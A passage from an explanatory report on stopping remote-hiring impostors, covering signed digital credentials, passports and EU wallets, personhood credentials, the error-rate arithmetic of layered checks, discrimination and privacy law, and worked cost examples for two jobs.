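A small example shows why a forger can't edit the file undetected. Suppose the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Software reduces the credential to a short number, say 4. The issuer raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the power of 3 and dividing by 33, which gives a remainder of 4. If a forger changes the name and the credential now reduces to 5, the old signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires the secret 7. Anyone could work out the secret in this example because 33 is easy to factor. Real systems use enormous numbers, or a different kind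 of mathematics that also has public and secret keys.

The random number in step 3 prevents someone from using a copied credential. Someone who steals the file but not the phone can't sign a new number, and a recording of an earlier exchange contains a different number.

In a common design, the issuer signs a scrambled version of each detail, called a hash, and the holder's phone reveals only the details the employer needs. An employer could otherwise work out a hidden birth date by hashing all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and looking for a match. To prevent this, the issuer mixes a long random value into each hash, and the phone discloses that value only when it reveals the detail.

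An AI image generator can draw a convincing driving licence, but it can't produce the licensing authority's digital signature. To get a genuine credential for an invented person such as Sam, the Federal Reserve's copywriter, a fraudster would have to fool the issuer. A deepfake might make that possible where people enrol remotely with a selfie.

### Passports, driving licences and the EU wallet

Many applicants already own a digital credential, because modern passports contain a chip with the holder's details and photograph, signed by the issuing country. Most newer phones can read the chip. An impostor who replaces the printed photograph can't change the one on the chip without invalidating the signature. Many chips also hold a secret key that never leaves them, so copying the data to another chip doesn't work either. An employer choosing a remote identity check should ask whether it reads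 the chip or only photographs the page.

Mobile driving licences put similar data on a phone. About 20 American states had introduced them by 2025. The first international standard, from 2021, covered showing the licence in person, and a specification for online use followed in 2024. The credential includes the portrait from the state's records, which most private employers otherwise can't see. An employer could compare that portrait with the person in the interview instead of relying on the applicant's photograph of a plastic card.

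In a broader effort, a 2024 European Union law requires every member state to offer at least one digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallets are meant to hold core identity data and other credentials, such as licences and diplomas, and to work across borders. Progress was uneven at the beginning of December 2026. Italy had offered digital versions of some documents in a government app since 2024, while Germany had planned its public launch for January 2027. An employer recruiting across Europe therefore can't yet expect every applicant to have a wallet. Banks and some other regulated businesses must accept the wallets from about a year after the deadline, but most employers have no such duty.

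Even when everybody can get a wallet, employers won't be able to require one. Under the law, using a wallet is voluntary, and people who don't use one must not be at a disadvantage in access to the labour market. Employers therefore have to keep another route open, and an impostor will choose whichever is weaker. The wallet could still clear many honest applicants quickly, leaving staff with fewer cases to examine by hand.

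### Signed degrees and employment records

Universities and employers can digitally sign credentials too. In 2025 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published the second version of its general format for such credentials. A graduate could present a signed degree in seconds, even if the university is slow to answer requests to confirm it.

A signed degree tied to Alex Reed's phone would have made it harder for the impostor to pass a degree check with Reed's details, because using it requires Reed's key, which no list of stolen personal details contains. However, the university must be careful about whom it gives the degree to. If it sends one to anyone who supplies Reed's details, the impostor can request it.

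A signature also doesn't prove that the issuer is trustworthy. A diploma mill can sign a degree, and a shell company like those in the Wang case can sign an employment record. The employer needs a list of recognised universities to catch diploma mills, but nobody keeps a complete list of honest companies. Even a true record doesn't show how well the person worked, or whether somebody else did the work for them.

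### One person, one account

Some hiring problems come from one person using many names. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. An issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder can use it on different websites without anyone being able to link the accounts.

One way to do this is for the phone to store a secret *s* and calculate a code *f*(*s*, website). The code is always the same for a given website but looks unrelated to the person's codes on other websites. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing why it is true, shows that *s* belongs to one of the issued credentials without revealing which one. If the holder tries to open a second account, the website receives the same code again.

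On a hiring platform, this would enforce limits such as Greenhouse's one "dream job" a month. The North Korean worker with 21 personas would get one mark instead of 21. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers so that no single organisation controls access. If a platform accepted four, the worker could hold four accounts, and 21 personas would require at least six people. The platform could also cap how many applications each person sends in a day, whether that person or a software agent writes them.

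The credential doesn't show a name, a nationality or any skill, so an employer would still need every other check. To protect privacy, it also gives the same person a different code on each platform, so a platform that catches someone cheating can permanently ban their code but can't warn other platforms.

Adler and colleagues base the idea on their claim that AI can't pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. These limits protect the credential from software acting alone, but they don't prevent a person from getting a credential honestly and then renting it out.

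World ID, the best-known system of this kind, comes from a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A device called an Orb photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code, and the system checks that nobody has enrolled with that code before. More than ten million people had enrolled by 2025. A black market in World ID accounts appeared in China as early as 2023. Spain's data-protection authority ordered a temporary halt to the collection of biometric data in 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered the deletion of data in 2025.

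### Verified profiles on job platforms

A verification badge on a professional profile may be the only evidence of identity a recruiter sees early in hiring, and its strength depends on the check behind it. On LinkedIn, one kind of verification uses an outside company that examines a government document. Another can require only a code sent to a work email address, which shows that the person could read that mailbox at the time. Neither check confirms the rest of the work history on the profile.

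The badge also reflects a past check, so someone else may be using the account now. According to the FBI's October 2026 notice, North Korean workers pay to use other people's professional networking accounts, which often contain years of legitimate activity, and apply for jobs with them. Older and better verified accounts are more useful for this purpose.

In the Tokyo case, the applicant's résumé listed Yoshii's profile. A badge on that profile would have been correct, but it would not have shown whether the man on the call was Yoshii. An interviewer can easily check this by sending a short code to the profile through the platform and asking the applicant to read it back. This exposes someone who has only copied a profile, but not someone who has rented the account.

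Freelance platforms can see much more about an account than recruiters can. The July alert recommends that they look for several accounts with the same identity document, one account used from many internet addresses in a short time, and improbably long working hours. According to the alert, some users also post false reviews of themselves, which makes the reputation scores employers rely on less reliable. An employer could ask a platform which identity documents it checks, whether it reads the chips in them, and when it last checked that the person using the account matched the verified face.

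### Who is left out and what applicants give up

| Design | Who may be left out | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting at the office | People who live far away, care for relatives or can't easily travel | The employer may learn of a disability or pregnancy before deciding |
| Notary or post office | People far from a branch, or with different names on different documents | Another organisation handles the document |
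| Digital licence or wallet | People without a recent phone or a participating issuer | Employers may ask for more than they need |
| Signed degree or job record | Graduates of closed universities, and people who have mostly worked for themselves | Employers may come to expect a complete history, including jobs an applicant would rather omit |
| Personhood credential | People who can't reach an issuer or won't give biometric data | A leaked iris pattern can't be replaced like a password |
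| Profile badge | People whose documents the checking company doesn't accept | An outside company receives the document and often a selfie |

Some privacy risks depend on technical choices that applicants never see. The driving-licence standard allows the verifier to fetch data from the issuer, so a state could learn every time someone applies for a job. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups campaigned against such designs. Two employers could also recognise the same person by comparing the issuer's signatures, even if the applicant gave neither employer a name. Issuers can reduce this risk by giving each phone a supply of single-use credentials.

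### Lending a credential

All the digital designs are vulnerable to lending. Phones usually require a fingerprint, face or passcode before they use a private key, but that doesn't prevent the owner from helping someone else. The owner can unlock the phone and hand it over, or stay at home and approve each request the impostor forwards. In either case the employer receives a valid signature, which shows that the owner's phone took part but not that the owner will do the job.

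Selling a wallet is riskier for the owner than lending it, because a buyer who can use it to open a bank account or sign a contract could run up debts in the seller's name. Many people who lend theirs will therefore probably keep the phone and approve requests one at a time. An employer can make that inconvenient by asking for a fresh signature and a live face comparison at the interview, on the first day and some weeks later. The owner then has to be available each time, and the impostor also has to get past the face comparison.

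Lending a credential also leaves better evidence than identity theft does. To catch laptop hosts such as Knoot and Prince, investigators had to trace the laptops to the hosts' homes. A credential signed with the lender's own key would lead investigators directly to the lender, although the lender could still claim that someone had stolen their phone.

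## Choosing the order and strictness of the checks

Every check stops some honest applicants as well as impostors. How many honest applicants it stops depends on who has to take it and what the employer does when it flags someone.

### One pipeline in numbers

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs and the employer runs a video check that misses 2.8% of fakes and rejects 11.1% of honest people. These rates come from a face-swap experiment by Firc and colleagues that involved only six volunteers, so they are an illustration, not a forecast.

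If 1% of 10,000 applicants are fake, the check flags 97 of the 100 fakes and 1,099 honest people, so only 8% of the people it flags are fake. If 10% of applicants are fake, about half of the people it flags are. These figures are imprecise because the experiment was small. With 1% fakes, the share of flagged applicants who are fake could be anywhere from about 4% to 25%, depending on where the actual false rejection rate lies within the margin of error.

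Now suppose everyone flagged takes a second, different check, and the employer rejects only those who fail both. The second check misses 10% of fakes and wrongly fails 10% of honest people.

| | 1% of applicants fake | 10% of applicants fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged by the video check | 97 | 972 |
| Honest people flagged by the video check | 1,099 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 49% |
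| Fakes who fail both checks | 87 | 875 |
| Honest people who fail both checks | 110 | 100 |
| Share of double failures who are fake | 44% | 90% |

With the extra check, the employer rejects only a tenth as many honest people, but 13 of every 100 fakes get through instead of three. An employer who rejected anyone failing either check would miss fewer than one fake in 300 but turn away a fifth of honest applicants.

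A fake applicant is 8.8 times as likely as an honest one to fail the video check (97.2% divided by 11.1%), and nine times as likely to fail the other check. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that an applicant is fake start at 1 to 99. Failing the video check raises them to 8.8 to 99, and failing both checks raises them to 79 to 99, a probability of 44%.

Multiplying the odds like this works only if the checks make unrelated mistakes. Suppose the extra check is another video detector that, like the first, makes mistakes when applicants have dark rooms or poor webcams. If it flags 95% of the remaining fakes and 80% of the remaining honest people, the share of correct flags rises only from 8% to 9.5%.

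Two checks can also miss the same fakes. The 2.8% figure applies to face swaps, not to stand-ins who use their own face. If three-quarters of the 100 fakes were stand-ins, as Pindrop's small North Korean sample suggests, the video check would miss about 67 of them. Most would also pass a better deepfake detector, but a former manager of the person they claim to be could see that the face is wrong.

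*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives an example in which one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, and a defence stops 90% of attacks but also disturbs 1% of honest interactions. Only 8.3% of the defence's interventions are correct. Stopping every attack would raise that to 9%, while cutting the share of honest interactions disturbed from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. An employer whose recruiters have begun to ignore alarms should therefore reduce false alarms before trying to catch more fakes.

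### When to check

Suppose the 10,000 people are applying for 40 vacancies, each with five finalists and one hire. The video check costs $2 per person, and investigating each flag takes half an hour of staff time, which costs $25. The table assumes that 1% of people are fake at every stage.

| | Everyone, at application | Finalists, before the last interview | New hires, before access |
|---|---|---|---|
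| People checked | 10,000 | 200 | 40 |
| People flagged | 1,196 | 24 | 5 |
| Cost | About $50,000 | About $1,000 | About $200 |
| Privacy | 9,960 people who won't get a job are recorded | 160 such people are recorded | Only new hires are recorded |
| Delay | Every application takes longer, and some people give up | A day or two near the end | A later start date if something goes wrong |
| Harm prevented | Wasted interviews, lost wages and stolen data | Lost wages, stolen data and an offer to the wrong person | Stolen data and most lost wages, but the runner-up may have taken another job |

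Ordinary screening probably removes many impostors before the final stage. The North Korean group that Nisos investigated received about one offer for every 2,200 applications, whereas Ashby's customers make one hire for every 291 applications. At those rates, if 10% of applications came from groups like that one, they would receive about 1.5% of offers. This is a rough comparison between different employers, and a more skilled group would get more offers.

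Most flags would still be wrong at a base rate of 1.5%. But a recruiter can carefully investigate 24 finalists, while 1,196 applicants would probably get form rejections.

For most remote jobs, it therefore makes sense to do the main identity check on finalists. When candidates apply, the employer can compare phone numbers and email addresses across applications, which costs almost nothing and requires no face scan. Before giving the new hire access, it should check again that they are the person it interviewed.

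### Matching strictness to access

Let *H* be the harm from letting an impostor in, *C* the harm from wrongly stopping an honest candidate, and *p* the chance that a particular candidate is an impostor. Stopping the candidate does less expected harm than letting them through when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*).

The court cases suggest rough values for *H*. Audits and repairs cost Matthew Knoot's victims about $125,000 per employer, and the Wang scheme's victims lost about $30,000 each. If *H* is $125,000 and losing a good candidate costs the employer $10,000, then under the rule the employer should reject anyone with more than a 7.4% chance of being fake. If 1% of applicants are fake, that would include everyone who fails the video check, even though 92% of them are honest.

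That result shows that the formula is flawed for rejections because it leaves out what the honest candidate loses. Counting that loss as $50,000, or half a year's pay at a $100,000 salary, raises the threshold to 32%, but the employer would still be rejecting people who are probably honest.

The formula works better for deciding whether to ask for more evidence. Suppose a further check costs $50 and would show for certain whether the applicant is a fraud. The check is worthwhile for the engineer if the chance of fraud is above 0.04%, which is true of practically every applicant. For a temporary job in which an impostor could cost the employer at most $2,400 in wages, the threshold is about 2%.

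A reasonable rule is to require more independent evidence as the access grows, while keeping the standard for rejecting someone high in every job.

| What the job can reach | What to confirm before granting access |
|---|---|
| Unimportant files, through an account that the employer can close at once | The right to work, the name on the payment account, and that the worker matches their document on a live call |
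| Customer records, or messages sent in the company's name | The above, plus a validated document, a software face match, and a past job confirmed through independent contact |
| Source code, payments or other people's accounts | All of the above, plus a meeting in person and the same face when the laptop changes hands |

Fisch and colleagues suggest asking the worker to read out the laptop's serial number during setup, to show that they have the machine. A helper could read it to them over the phone, so the worker should hold the laptop up to the camera.

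Hiring someone for a low-access role still carries the legal risk of paying a person under sanctions. Fisch and colleagues say that US authorities have not taken action against any company that unknowingly hired a North Korean worker, but that companies with poor controls could face criminal liability.

### Who is wrongly rejected

An average false rejection rate can hide large differences between people. The best independent evidence on remote identity checks comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for the US government. In its study, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, 3,991 people tried five commercial products, photographing their own identity cards and faces on their own phones outside a laboratory.

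Of the five products tested, the best wrongly rejected 10.5% of people, three rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again after a bad photograph. A service that allows retries should reject fewer people. However, the results exclude anyone who gave up before finishing all five, and the researchers think those people may have been less comfortable with the technology.

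One product wrongly rejected 15.8% of participants on average, but more than 21.3% of Black participants and of those with the darkest skin tones. Another was unusually favourable to Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. Two products, including the one with the lowest error rate, showed no significant differences between groups, so accuracy and equal treatment don't have to conflict.

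The researchers called a product equitable if every group's rate fell within a margin calculated from the sample size. For the best product that margin was 4.5 percentage points, so a group could be rejected 14% of the time instead of 10.5% and the product would still pass. NIST's guidelines are stricter, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software. They cap each group's error rate at 1.25 times the overall rate, which would be about 13% here if the cap applied to the whole process.

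Small tests can easily miss such differences. The *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs found consistent results across demographic groups among 148 volunteers, and the liveness check rejected none of them. But if everyone in a group of 30 passed, the actual rate of false rejections for that demographic could still be nearly 10%.

The GSA study compared people by age, gender, race and skin tone, but not by disability. A blind person may struggle to frame a selfie, someone with facial paralysis may be unable to smile on request, and someone with a tremor may run out of time. A strict time limit is also unfair to people who have a slow connection or get instructions in an unfamiliar language.

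The genuine cards in Homeland Security's 2025 document test came from Maryland and California, according to Biometric Update, so the results are a poor guide to how the same software handles foreign documents, such as a Nigerian passport. Voice detectors also need testing across accents before an employer relies on them.

These errors may also affect the same person repeatedly. If a product rejects one honest person in ten at random, someone who applies to ten employers will pass most of the checks. But someone whose identity card the product can't read will fail at every employer that uses it. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* said researchers would examine which steps and phones caused most rejections, but the published study leaves the causes to future work.

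Employers should offer every applicant an equally thorough alternative, such as a call with a trained staff member, without asking why they need it.

### Privacy and discrimination law

The European Union and the United Kingdom give special protection to face data that software uses to identify someone. Consent is a doubtful legal basis for collecting it in hiring, because applicants may not feel free to refuse. EU law also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, which is another reason for a person to investigate each flag.

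Illinois has one of the strictest biometric laws in the United States. Before scanning someone's face, a company must explain in writing why it is doing so and how long it will keep the data, and must get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation. An employer that negligently scanned 10,000 applicants in Illinois without releases could face claims of $10 million, compared with $200,000 if it scanned only 200 finalists.

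American law also forbids discrimination by national origin. An employer can hold an accent against someone only if it seriously interferes with the work. Requiring extra checks only for people with foreign names, accents or degrees would therefore be risky, even if known impostors often share those traits. It is safer to give every finalist for a job the same checks and to base any further ones on specific evidence.

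### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that ranks applicants, but the outcome could also matter to companies that sell fraud checks. Derek Mobley, who says employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday in 2023.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join a nationwide age-discrimination claim. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants can sue over practices that disadvantage older people, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In June, she let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California law for applicants in other states. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software uses "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment history.

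No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the arguments Workday filed on 10 November, its latest in the case. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Judge Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

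The proxy claim matters for fraud checks because a warning sign such as a new phone number could also be a proxy for being a recent immigrant. An employer that uses such signs should test whether they flag some groups more often, and record which check flagged each applicant and what happened next. That test requires data about those groups. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages.

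HR Dive also mentions a lawsuit alleging that Eightfold AI used unverified outside sources to compile reports on applicants without their knowledge. An employer that searches the web for evidence that an applicant is real should tell the applicant and let them correct mistakes.

### The EU's rules for recruitment software

The EU's AI Act treats software that ranks or filters job applicants as high-risk. The EU has postponed the start of the duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Suppliers will then have to manage risks, document their software and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to assign trained people to oversee the software, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell candidates that it is in use.

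Having a person make the final decision won't necessarily exempt an employer. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision. The draft guidelines also cover freelancers, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, so hiring contractors instead of employees doesn't avoid the rules.

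The Act's high-risk category for biometrics excludes software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be. But a deepfake score that helps determine who is shortlisted could still count as high-risk recruitment software. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned software that infers people's emotions from their face or voice at work, with narrow exceptions, and the Commission's guidance applies the ban to recruitment. An employer in the EU therefore can't use a product sold as a way to spot impostors from nervousness in their face or voice.

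The 2026 amendment also widened the legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect bias, according to Orrick. This should make it easier to tell whether a check rejects some groups more often than others.

### Testing the whole pipeline

An employer can measure its own error rates by sending trial applicants through the process. Its lawyers and security team should approve the plan in writing. Volunteers can play impostors by borrowing each other's identities with consent, so nobody has to forge official documents or use a stranger's name. The employer should add interview slots for the volunteers so they don't take places from real candidates.

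*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends pairing each attack with an honest case that looks similar. If one trial impostor has a poor connection and a recent change of address, an honest trial applicant should have them too. Otherwise a check could score well just by flagging everyone with a poor connection. Recruiters should know that trials will take place, but not when. The paper warns that knowing this may change how often they stop an attack, so the employer should report what the recruiters knew.

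Suppose an employer runs 120 trial attacks, randomly assigning half to its new checks and half to its old process. It also sends 100 honest trial applicants through the new checks.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prevention | Attacks stopped before access, divided by all attacks | 54 of 60, or 90% |
| Improvement over the old process | New prevention rate minus old rate | 90% − 25% (15 of 60), or 65 points |
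| Undisturbed honest passage | Honest applicants who pass without unnecessary intervention | 95 of 100, or 95% |
| Precision if 1% of applicants are fake | 0.01 × 90% ÷ (0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 5%) | 15% |
| Decision margin | Time of granting access minus time of the alarm | Positive if the alarm came early enough |

In the trial, 54 of the 59 people stopped by the new checks were impostors, a precision of 92%. The employer should not plan around that figure, because more than a third of the people who took the new checks were impostors. It should instead recalculate precision for several plausible base rates, as the table does for 1%.

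Even a trial this large leaves a lot of uncertainty. The true prevention rate could be between about 79% and 96%. The true share of honest applicants who pass could be 89% or 98%, which would make precision at a 1% base rate about 8% or 31%, respectively. An employer too small to run such a trial could ask its vendor for comparable results or pool trials with other companies.

The employer should also test the checks against attacks their designers haven't seen, without changing the checks during the test. If it adjusts a detector after every failed trial and then repeats the same trials, the results will make the protection look better than it is.

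### A remote engineer with system access

A company is hiring a remote engineer who will be able to change live systems. It receives 254 applications and takes no face scans at that stage. Its software looks for contact details that appear in more than one application, and a recruiter reviews any matches.

All five finalists take the same remote identity check, which reads the chip in a passport where possible. With each finalist's permission, the company calls a past employer on a number it found independently and asks a former manager to look at a picture from the interview. A finalist who fails one check gets a different one. The company rejects a finalist only if independent evidence contradicts their identity or they refuse every reasonable alternative.

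The company then meets the person it wants to hire, which costs $600 in travel. If 1.5% of such offers would otherwise go to impostors, at a cost of $125,000 each, the expected loss is $1,875 per hire, so the meeting pays for itself if it stops at least a third of the impostors. If each impostor instead cost $30,000, the loss per employer in the Wang scheme, the expected loss would be only $450, and the meeting would be worthwhile only if the company also counted the wages and data an impostor could take. It probably should count these if the job includes control of live systems.

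A staff member hands over the laptop at that meeting. The engineer works with test data for the first weeks, and gets access to live systems after explaining some of their own work on a call with someone who attended the interviews.

### A temporary role with little access

The same company needs someone to label product photographs from home for three weeks, at a total cost of $2,400. The worker will see only pictures already on the company's website.

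At the same 1.5% rate, the expected loss from an impostor is $36, so a $600 meeting would cost more than it could save. The company makes the legally required work-authorisation check, compares the worker with their document on a ten-minute video call, and confirms that the payment account is in the worker's name. It doesn't need a face scan. It pays weekly after checking samples of the work, and sets the worker's company account to close automatically when the contract ends.

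This would let some impostors through, particularly people using a lent identity. The company accepts this risk because an impostor could do little damage, but only for this job. If it later offers the worker a permanent post with access to customer records, the worker should go through the same checks as any other finalist.
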